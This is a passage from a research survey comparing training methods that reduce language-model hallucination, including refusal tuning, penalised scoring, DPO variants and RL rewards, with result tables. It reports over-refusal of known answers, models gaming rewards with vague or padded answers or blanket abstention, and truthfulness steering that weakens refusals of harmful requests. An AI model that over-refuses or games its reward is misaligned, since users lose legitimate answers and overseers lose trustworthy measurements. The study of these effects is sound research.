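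The marking step probably explains the poor result on familiar ParaRel questions. The base model answered 41.5% of them correctly, and ordinary tuning raised this to 66.5%. With some practice, then, the model could answer many questions it had first got wrong, but R-Tuning-R trained it to decline them. R-Tuning-R's answer rate of 44% is close to the base model's accuracy. In the other tests, ordinary tuning improved accuracy by only 2 to 7 points, so the base model's failures better predicted what the tuned model would get wrong.

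The smallest model hardly learned to choose which questions to answer. On familiar MMLU subjects it answered 5.8% of the questions and got 22% of those right, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Zhang and colleagues also tested questions that have no answer, such as one about the lifespan of the "Leogoteo", an invented animal. The largest model declined to answer 96% to 98% of them after training with the main version of R-Tuning, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary tuning. But these tests contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

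### Separate scores for proper and excessive caution

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, compare a model's answers before and after tuning. Among the questions it originally failed to answer correctly, let $D_u$ be the number it now declines and $W_u$ the number it now gets wrong. Among the $N_k$ questions it originally got right, let $D_k$ be the number it now declines. The scores are

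$$\text{prudence} = \frac{D_u}{D_u + W_u}, \qquad \text{over-conservativeness} = \frac{D_k}{N_k}$$

The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. Models that never decline and models that always decline both get 50%.

The researchers tuned Llama 2 Chat 13B on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted it as known if at least one was right. They then built the training answers in several ways:

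- In the "absolute" version, the target for a known question is one of the model's own correct answers, and the target for an unknown question is a fixed apology.
- In the "confidence" version, a correct answer follows a phrase such as "I'm about 90% confident", which reflects how many of the ten samples were right. The phrase can be a number or a verbal description.
- The "multisample" version includes all ten samples and replaces each wrong one with a refusal. A question with seven right samples thus supplies seven answers and three refusals.

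These are the results on other TriviaQA questions:

| Version | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 73.7% |
| Ordinary tuning | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 71.5% |
| Prompt that permits declining | 33.8% | 12.5% | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence, verbal | 58.9% | 10.7% | 74.1% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 75.9% | 68.9% |

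Tuning worked better than the prompt, which produced less prudence and more over-refusal than the absolute version. Verbal confidence raised prudence by another 11 points and hardly increased over-refusal. Accuracy with verbal confidence looks almost unchanged, partly because Yang and colleagues count as correct any reply that contains the right answer, even if it also expresses doubt.

The honesty score weights both kinds of caution equally, although the model knew the answers to most of these questions. With the multisample version, the model declined 15.9% of the 73.7% it had answered correctly, or 11.7 out of every 100 questions, and avoided at most 17.8 wrong answers per 100. On Non-AmbigQA, which comes from another source, over-conservativeness rose to 24.4%.

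Two further test sets contain questions the model either could not have known or had already answered correctly. The first has 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023, after the model's knowledge ends. The absolute version declined 34.2% of them, the verbal confidence version 79.9% and the multisample version 86.2%. The second has 1,000 questions that the original model answered correctly, and the three versions declined 8.0%, 3.6% and 9.4% of these, respectively. Ordinary tuning, in which about a quarter of the training answers were beyond the model's knowledge, reduced accuracy on the second set from 100% to 87.7% without producing any refusals, much as Schulman's argument implies.

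Over-refusal did not seem to spread to other kinds of request. On tasks such as summarisation and creative writing, GPT-4 rated the original model's helpfulness at 8.62 out of 10 and the verbal confidence and multisample versions at 8.61 and 8.56.

### Why refusals spread to known questions

The same apology can be the target for thousands of questions, whereas a fact is usually the target for only one. Training can therefore reduce the loss on all those examples at once by making the apology more probable after every question. This is the reverse of the theatre example, because the model learns a habit of declining instead of a habit of answering.

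Suppose the model can't tell apart the questions in some group, and the developer has marked 40% of them as unknown. The loss is lowest when the model gives the refusal a 40% probability on each question. If it splits the remaining 60% between two answers, at 35% and 25%, the refusal is the most probable reply. A program that always picks the most probable reply will then decline every question in the group, including the 60% marked as known.

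Errors in marking questions as known or unknown make this worse. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, a test that samples one answer will mark the question as unknown 30% of the time. Yang and colleagues used ten samples and a low threshold, so they would almost never mark such a question as unknown. But their rule also has an 89% chance of marking a question as known when the model answers it correctly only 20% of the time, which may be why the absolute version was less prudent.

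The marks can also be wrong for the setting where people will use the model. A question the model can't answer from memory may be easy when the prompt includes a suitable document. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* describes a 2025 study of this case. The researchers chose between a correct answer and a refusal based on what the model knew when it had its documents.

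*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of over-refusal. The study applied knowledge probing, a simple form of refusal training, to eight instruction-tuned models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. This method keeps a model's correct answers to training questions and replaces its wrong ones with a refusal. The share of TriviaQA questions that the models answered correctly fell by 9.2 to 22.0 percentage points.

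The loss of right answers was larger on unfamiliar questions. Google's Gemma 2 9B lost about a sixth of its right answers on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, its share of right answers fell from 37.0% to 15.7%. One would expect this if the model is worse at recognising what it knows on such questions and defaults to refusing.

### Checking an answer before giving it

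Altinisik and colleagues propose a remedy called VeriFY, which trains the model to test its own answer before deciding whether to give it. Suppose the question is what the capital of Canada is:

1. The model gives a first answer, for example "Toronto".
2. It asks a probing question, such as which Canadian city is the seat of the national government.
3. It answers the probing question, for example with "Ottawa".
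4. It answers the original question again in light of that reply.
5. It judges whether its first and second answers agree. If they do, it gives the answer, and if they don't, it declines.

Each model wrote the answers in its own training examples, and a larger model wrote the probing questions and the consistency judgments. The researchers kept an example only if the first answer was right and the two answers agreed, or the first answer was wrong and they disagreed.

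Training on these examples in the usual way would also teach the model its wrong answers. The researchers therefore left the wrong answers out of the loss. If $s_j$ is a stage of the written check and $H_j$ is 1 when that stage contains a wrong answer, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{j:\,H_j=0}\;\sum_{t \in s_j} \log p_\theta(t \mid \text{everything before } t)$$

The wrong answer stays in the text, so the model can learn how to respond to it without learning to produce it. These are the results for three of the eight models on TriviaQA:

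| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Original | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| | Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 28.8% |
| | VeriFY | 74.3% | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Original | 55.5% | 40.5% | 4.0% |
| | Knowledge probing | 33.5% | 5.7% | 60.8% |
| | VeriFY | 50.0% | 13.7% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 79.9% | 14.8% | 5.3% |
| | Knowledge probing | 70.2% | 9.5% | 20.3% |
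| | VeriFY | 75.0% | 10.1% | 15.0% |

The paper's abstract reports that VeriFY reduced hallucination rates by 9.7–53.3% and recall by 0.4–5.7%, but does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes. Neither interpretation matches the TriviaQA results. Across the eight models, this version of VeriFY reduced wrong answers by 4.7 to 28.7 percentage points (32% to 70% in relative terms) and right answers by 1.2 to 6.2 points (about 2% to 10%).

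When the researchers trained Gemma 2 9B on the full VeriFY checks, including wrong answers, it got 70.5% right and 6.6% wrong. Both figures are better than with knowledge probing, so the written check seems to help the model tell which of its answers are right. A higher share of right answers alone would not show this, because VeriFY models also answer more often than models trained with knowledge probing.

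Leaving the wrong answers out of the loss increased the number of right answers in all eight models, but also the number of wrong answers in five. In those five, at least part of the increase may be because the models less often declined to answer.

A consistency check can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. Such mistakes are also missing from the training data, because the researchers discarded examples in which a wrong first answer agreed with the second. The check can make the model withhold a right answer, too. In one training example, the model first said Eisenhower was president when the *Peanuts* comic strip began, then correctly said it was Truman. The target was a refusal because the two answers disagreed.

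On HotpotQA, VeriFY preserved Gemma 2 9B's right answers on 30.2% of questions, compared with 15.7% for knowledge probing. But it also left wrong answers on 23.7% of questions, compared with 8.5% for knowledge probing. A user who mainly wants to avoid false statements might prefer knowledge probing there.

The training examples also have to suit the model being trained. Altinisik and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on checks written by a Qwen model, and Gemma declined to answer only 1.5% of TriviaQA questions. A developer who switches to a base model from another family would probably have to write the checks again.

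### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

A developer who compares models by accuracy alone would reject most of these methods. A 2025 paper from OpenAI argues that such comparisons are a major reason hallucinations survive later training, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) presents the argument in *Nature*.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining. The OpenAI paper compares two models with the same knowledge, and the one that guesses when unsure scores higher than the one that always admits uncertainty. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in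 three attempts.

Teaching a model more facts can't eliminate hallucination, because some facts are too rare to learn reliably. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the pre-training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. For such questions, a model can dependably avoid a false answer only by saying it does not know.

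The proposed remedy is to change the scoring of existing tests. The tester chooses a confidence threshold $t$ and gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$E = p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If the model is 60% confident, the expected score for answering is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.2, so it should answer.

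The rule can also change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, o4-mini scores higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini if there is no penalty for wrong answers, but the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, which gave far fewer wrong answers, leads at any threshold above about 4%. The Omniscience Index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is the same rule with $t = 0.5$.

The same calculation shows when refusal training is worth its cost. If training removes $\Delta R$ right answers and $\Delta W$ wrong ones, the scores before and after are equal at

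$$t^* = \frac{\Delta R}{\Delta R + \Delta W}$$

The trained model scores higher than its baseline only if the threshold is above $t^*$. The baseline is an ordinarily tuned model for R-Tuning-R and the original model for the other methods.

| Method and test | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Break-even threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning-R, LLaMA 13B, familiar ParaRel | 28.2 points | 27.8 points | 0.50 |
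| R-Tuning-R, LLaMA 13B, other ParaRel | 18.9 points | 51.0 points | 0.27 |
| Knowledge probing, Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 12.7 points | 15.1 points | 0.46 |
| VeriFY, Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 2.7 points | 12.3 points | 0.18 |
| Knowledge probing, Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 9.7 points | 5.3 points | 0.65 |
| VeriFY, Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 4.9 points | 4.7 points | 0.51 |

Someone writing a medical reference might set the threshold at 0.9 and would prefer the trained model in every row, while someone looking for ideas to check later might set it at 0.3 and would prefer it in only two. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest break-even thresholds because it was already right on 84% of the questions it answered. When a model knows more, it has fewer errors to avoid, so over-refusal matters more.

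The rule works only if $p$ is a reasonable estimate of the model's chance of being right, and changing the score does not by itself teach a model to make that estimate. A poorly calibrated model will still guess or decline at the wrong times. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes how some reinforcement learning methods use the rule as a training reward.

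### Side effects on refusals of harmful requests

Models also decline requests for safety reasons, and methods that reduce hallucination can weaken these refusals. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested two existing methods that make a model more truthful by changing its internal activations while it generates text. Both made Llama 3 8B Instruct more factually accurate, but they also made it comply with more of the harmful requests in two safety tests, AdvBench and StrongReject.

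The researchers also trained a small added component on false answers to TruthfulQA questions, which gave them a direction in the model's activations that leads towards hallucination. They could then steer the model the opposite way, with these results:

| Steering away from hallucination | TruthfulQA accuracy | Harmful compliance, AdvBench | Harmful compliance, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
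| Strength 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Strength 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| Strength 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came at strengths that also severely damaged safety refusals. To find out why, Mahmoud and colleagues switched off the model's attention heads one at a time. Some heads that supported false answers also supported refusals of harmful requests. When the researchers altered the 20 heads with the most overlap, the model complied with harmful requests much more often.

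These experiments edit a model's activations rather than train it to say "I don't know". Their steering makes the model more willing to give information, whereas refusal-aware tuning makes it less willing, so their effects on safety may differ. Yang and colleagues ran safety tests on their honesty tuning and report no sign that it compromised safety. Strong steering may also disrupt many behaviours at once. Steering equally hard in a random direction would help show how much of the damage is specific to truthfulness.

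Mahmoud and colleagues propose that developers who fine-tune a model further identify the internal features involved in safety refusals and prevent the training from changing them. They report that this preserved both the refusals and the model's performance on its tasks.

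## Comparison with preference tuning and reinforcement learning

Refusal-aware tuning uses a model's wrong answers to decide which questions the model should refuse, but it usually leaves those answers out of the loss. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning can penalize a particular answer. If the model wrote that answer itself, the training directly discourages a mistake the model makes.

### How DPO uses a pair of answers

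DPO takes a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before this stage, usually the instruction-tuned model:

$$m = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's probability, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The margin $m$ measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than the copy does. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the copy.

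Suppose a user asks what year the mountaineer was born, and the correct answer is 1931. The model writes two answers, "He was born in 1929" and "I don't know when he was born", and a checker prefers the second. The frozen copy gives the false date a probability of 6% and the abstention 2%. At the start of training the model is identical to the copy, so $m$ is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training brings both answers to 3%, $m$ rises to ln 3, or 1.10, and with $\beta = 1$ the loss falls to 0.29. Instruction tuning on the abstention would have taken probability from 1931 as readily as from 1929, whereas the DPO pair specifically penalizes 1929.

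The loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If both had fallen to 1%, the loss would still be 0.29, and the lost probability would have gone to answers outside the pair, including other false dates. DPO also cannot check facts, so the result depends on how the developer ranks the answers.

### Ranking answers by factual accuracy

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, showed that a program can rank a model's answers without human labels. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the program scores each answer for truthfulness, and the higher-scoring answer in every possible pair becomes the preferred one. Their training set had ten biographies for each of 288 people, which gave up to 45 pairs per person and 12,960 in total.

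They scored answers either by FActScore or by the model's confidence, which needs no reference text. For the confidence score, GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, and the base model answers it 20 times. If 70% of the answers to "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?" are 1955 and 30% are 1953, the claim scores $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, which is the chance that a randomly drawn answer is right if the model is well calibrated. A vague question can lower the score even when the model has learned the fact. For example, "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could draw "basketball" as well as "cello".

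The tuned 7-billion-parameter models had error rates 53% lower than Llama 2 Chat's for biographies of new people and 50% lower for questions about new medical conditions. Llama 2 Chat is a general assistant trained on human preferences, while Tian and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, so some of the difference probably comes from specialisation. The instruction-tuned starting model is a more informative baseline. On medical questions, factuality tuning was the only method they tested that produced more correct statements and fewer incorrect ones than that model. Ranking by FActScore worked better than ranking by the model's confidence.

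### A preference for long answers, and for unfamiliar facts

FLAME, whose instruction-tuning stage replaced human answers with the model's own, also has a preference stage. In the pilot experiment on biographies, Lin and colleagues first built pairs from Llama 2 7B's outputs, preferring biographies it wrote with retrieved documents over those it wrote without them. The preferred biographies were much more accurate, yet DPO on these pairs lowered the model's FActScore from 35.7% to 23.5% and raised its unsupported claims from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography. When the model wrote both biographies in each pair without retrieved documents and the researchers ranked them by FActScore, the score rose from 37.9% to 41.6%.

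Preference tuning has the same weakness as instruction tuning. If the preferred answer contains facts the model can't recall, the model learns to imitate a better-informed writer.

The tuned Llama 2 70B graded its own answers to general instructions for overall quality, and the researchers made preference pairs from these grades. They added 3,315 pairs for instructions that call for facts, ranked by the share of claims that a retrieval system could support. They dropped any factual pair whose quality grades differed by more than half a point on a five-point scale, so that factual accuracy would not compete with helpfulness. The table shows results on 183 biographies. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to general instructions over those of the model in the second row.

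| Llama 2 70B | Win rate | FActScore | Supported claims per biography | Unsupported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Ordinary, then DPO on quality | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Ordinary, then DPO on facts | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Ordinary, then DPO on both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| FLAME instruction tuning | 29.1% | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 |
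| FLAME, then DPO on quality | 50.4% | 46.3% | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| FLAME, then DPO on both | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |

DPO on quality made the judge prefer the model's answers much more often, but it also added about eight unsupported claims to each biography. Answers became 64% longer on the general instructions and 22% longer on biographies. The grader favored detail, and the model added it whether or not it had the facts to support it. Llama 2 70B Chat, which Meta tuned on its own preference data, fits the pattern, with 43.6 unsupported claims per biography.

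The share of supported claims doesn't always fall, though. On the 241 factual instructions from AlpacaEval, DPO on quality raised the share from 38.6% to 41.6%, but unsupported claims also rose, from 29.0 to 34.6 per answer. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on which measure is used.

Adding factual pairs recovered some but not all of the loss on biographies. The complete FLAME model made nine more unsupported claims and six more supported claims per biography than the version with only FLAME's instruction tuning.

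### Correcting the ranking itself

Asked for the capital of Australia, an annotator may prefer a confident, elaborate answer that names Sydney to the single word "Canberra". Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, use this example to introduce F-DPO, which makes two changes to ordinary DPO. Each answer gets a label $h$, 0 if it is factual and 1 if it is hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It then subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the two labels differ:

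$$L_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big), \qquad \Delta h = h_l - h_w$$

In the Australian pair, the swap makes "Canberra" the preferred answer, and $\Delta h$ is 1. If both answers are factual or both are hallucinated, $\Delta h$ is 0 and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 100. In ordinary DPO, the gradient that pushes the two answers apart is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$, so it shrinks as they separate. With $\beta = 0.1$, this factor falls from 0.5 at $m = 0$ to less than 0.01 at $m = 50$, where the corresponding factor in F-DPO is still above 0.99. The penalty thus gives factual pairs more weight than pairs that differ only in style.

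The researchers took preference pairs from Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000, and had GPT-4o-mini label each answer. They also had a language model insert plausible errors into factual answers to create more pairs with a clear difference. The final set had 45,000 pairs. GPT-4o-mini then scored the tuned models' answers to held-out prompts from 0 to 10, and an answer below 5 counted as a hallucination.

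| Model | Before further training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

The best-known result from this work is the drop in Qwen 3 8B's hallucination rate from 42.4% to 8.4%. Chaduvula and colleagues call the starting point the "base model", but it is the instruction-tuned model that Alibaba released. A comparison with ordinary DPO on the same collection better isolates the effect of the factual labels, and it shows a drop from 30.2% to 8.4%. Most of that drop came from the penalty, which gave 15.0% without swapping mislabelled pairs, while swapping without the penalty gave 28.0%.

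Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models, much as the quality grades did in FLAME. F-DPO produced a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven, but Gemma 2 2B still hallucinated more than it had before any further training, and Gemma 2 9B's rate hardly changed.

GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training labels and graded the results, so a model could score higher by learning what this judge accepts. The researchers report a correlation of 0.8 between its scores and human ones on a sample. F-DPO also improved results on TruthfulQA, which has its own answer key, but by a smaller margin. Qwen 2.5 14B picked the right option in 50.0% of questions before further training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

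That test also included instruction tuning on only factually correct answers. This reached 39.3%, compared with 37.1% for ordinary instruction tuning and 50.0% for the model without instruction tuning. Using only correct answers therefore helped slightly but didn't make up for the loss from tuning.

### Why a reward for right answers encourages guessing

DPO usually works from a fixed set of pairs, which grow out of date as the model changes. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers during training. The main RL studies on hallucination use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers with rewards $r_1$ to $r_n$, and each answer gets an advantage:

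$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Even an answer with a low reward becomes more probable if the rest of its group received lower rewards.

The usual reward separates right answers from everything else. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, added a third value, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers a question four times and is right once, abstains once and is wrong twice:

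| Answer | Two-valued reward | Advantage | Three-valued reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

The two-valued reward is the same for an abstention as for a wrong answer, so training favours guessing for the same reason that tests scored by accuracy do. Over many questions, the model stops abstaining. If every answer in the group is wrong or an abstention, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

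The three-valued reward scores an abstention higher than a wrong answer. An abstention's advantage also depends on the rest of the group. It is positive when wrong answers outnumber right ones and negative when the reverse is true. Training therefore pushes the model to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and to answer those it usually gets right, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. Nobody has to label the questions as known or unknown beforehand, and the incentive changes as the model improves.

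### Results for the three-valued reward

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in several ways on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other question sets. They did this with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. The figures are averages over the four tests, and the remainder of each 100% is the share of questions the model declined to answer.

| Training | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
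|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Instruction tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| DPO | – | – | 41.0% | 51.1% |
| Repeated DPO, best round | – | – | 44.3% | 31.7% |
| RL, two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| RL, three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

Instruction tuning on the reference answers eliminated abstentions and, without documents, also made the model less accurate. RL with the two-valued reward also eliminated abstentions but raised the share of right answers. Without documents, the three-valued reward lowered the share of right answers by only 1.1 points but lowered the share of wrong answers by 32.6 points. R-Tuning lowered the share of right answers by 12.2 points and the share of wrong answers by 19.6 points.

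Repeated DPO, in which the model writes new answers for new preference pairs after each round, came closer to RL than a single round did. But its results were unstable. The average share of wrong answers fell to 31.7% in the third round, then rose to 42.8% in the fourth.

RL also generalised better than R-Tuning to a different kind of task, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Before either kind of training, the model solved 83.0% of the problems. After R-Tuning it declined to answer 91.3% and solved 2.4%, whereas after RL with the three-valued reward it declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

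The outcome depends on the grader and on the reward for abstaining. In the main experiments, a language model judged whether each answer was right. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule-based check, the share of wrong answers on CRAG fell to 3.6%, but the model abstained on almost everything and gave almost no right answers. Such a simple check probably rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, which makes abstaining the safest choice. On CRAG with documents, the model abstained on 15.4% of questions when the reward for abstaining was −0.5, 24.0% when it was 0, and 33.7% when it was 0.5.

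### An all-or-nothing reward for long answers

A biography can't simply be right or wrong by comparison with a reference answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, give a long answer a reward of 1 if a checker finds nothing in it that contradicts retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. They call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward. The steps are as follows:

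1. Before training, a search engine finds up to ten web pages for each prompt, and the researchers store them.
2. During training, the model answers the prompt, and a program picks the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages.
3. Another model, Qwen 3 32B, reads the whole answer together with the passages and looks for contradictions.

An answer of "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the full reward, and a model could get a perfect score by declining to answer every question. A penalty for moving away from the original model discourages this, because the penalty is smaller if the model keeps its right answers and changes only the wrong ones.

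Chen and colleagues compared this reward with other methods on Qwen 3 8B, a model that had already completed all its training stages. For instruction tuning, they generated eight answers to each prompt with the model and trained it on the one with the highest share of supported claims. For DPO, they paired the two answers with the largest difference in that share, provided their lengths were within 10% of each other. The table gives the share of unsupported claims in biographies, the share of wrong answers on PopQA (short factual questions) and the win rate on general instructions in AlpacaEval.

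| Training | Unsupported claims, biographies | Wrong answers, PopQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 71.2% | 54.7% |
| Instruction tuning | 75.3% | 70.4% | 55.7% |
| DPO | 66.9% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| RL, general quality | 80.4% | 68.8% | 55.0% |
| RL, share of supported claims | 51.7% | 43.6% | 42.2% |
| RL, all-or-nothing | 45.8% | 26.8% | 53.9% |

Instruction tuning on the most factual of the model's own answers had almost no effect. If the model has little accurate information about a person, even the best of eight biographies contains many false claims, and tuning trains the model to produce those claims too. DPO did somewhat better with answers from the same source because it could also use the worst ones as negative examples.

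Rewarding general quality made biographies less accurate, as in FLAME. Rewarding the share of supported claims made them much more accurate but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 12.5 points. The model raised this share by adding true but irrelevant statements and by keeping to general statements that were unlikely to be false. Under the all-or-nothing reward, adding true statements doesn't compensate for a false one.

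With the all-or-nothing reward, the number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions. Its share of right answers fell by only about 2 percentage points, from roughly 20% to 18%, while its share of wrong answers fell by 44.4 points, a relative reduction of 62%. The paper's abstract misreports the 44.4-point drop as "44.4% fewer" incorrect answers. When the prompt required an answer to every question, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training hadn't erased the facts the model now left out.

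The checker looks only for contradictions with the stored pages, so a fabricated detail that those pages don't cover doesn't lower the reward. Training is also sensitive to the balance between reward and penalty. With a weak penalty, the model learned to give very short answers that were safe but uninformative, and the researchers had to triple the penalty to prevent this. The comparison with instruction tuning and DPO is also somewhat uneven, because those methods used one fixed set of answers, while RL kept generating and checking new ones, which takes far more computation.

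### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also give its best answer and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method called RLCR. The model ends its reasoning with an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

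If the model has a 60% chance of being right and gives its confidence as 1, its reward is 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.2. If it gives its confidence as 0.6, the reward is 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36, which is the highest average any confidence can produce. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an average reward of $p^2$ when the model's stated confidence is accurate, so the average reward is also highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right.

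The squared penalty never makes it worthwhile for a model to give an answer it knows to be wrong, but a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score confidence, can. With the logarithmic penalty, a model with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average even with an accurate $q$, but it could earn 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B directly from the base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each prompt, so some prompts had too little evidence to answer the question. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

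| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RL, right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for right answers was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, as would be expected if its confidence were near 100% on every question. RLCR was wrong about as often, so it did not reduce hallucination in the sense of fewer false answers. However, users can use its confidence scores to decide which answers to distrust, and a developer could replace answers below a chosen score with abstentions. The scores were much less reliable on unfamiliar tests, though still better than those of the other two models.

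### Successive stages of one released model

All these comparisons come from researchers who were proposing one of the methods in the table. Becker and colleagues instead measured OLMo 3 7B Instruct, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. They compared the three checkpoints with two models they had tuned from the same base model, one on the original Open Assistant answers and one with Recall Rewrite, which removes claims the base model can't recall. The counts of unsupported claims are derived from the other figures.

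| OLMo 3 7B | Refusals (of 500 biographies) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported-claim share | Share on WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released, after instruction tuning | 9 | 4,638 | about 10,500 | 30.7% | 77.9% |
| Released, after DPO | 200 | 5,230 | about 6,200 | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| Released, after RL | 229 | 4,860 | about 4,500 | 51.8% | 78.5% |
| Open Assistant, original answers | 3 | 5,347 | about 9,000 | 37.3% | 77.9% |
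| Open Assistant, Recall Rewrite | 120 | 3,730 | about 4,200 | 47.3% | 82.7% |

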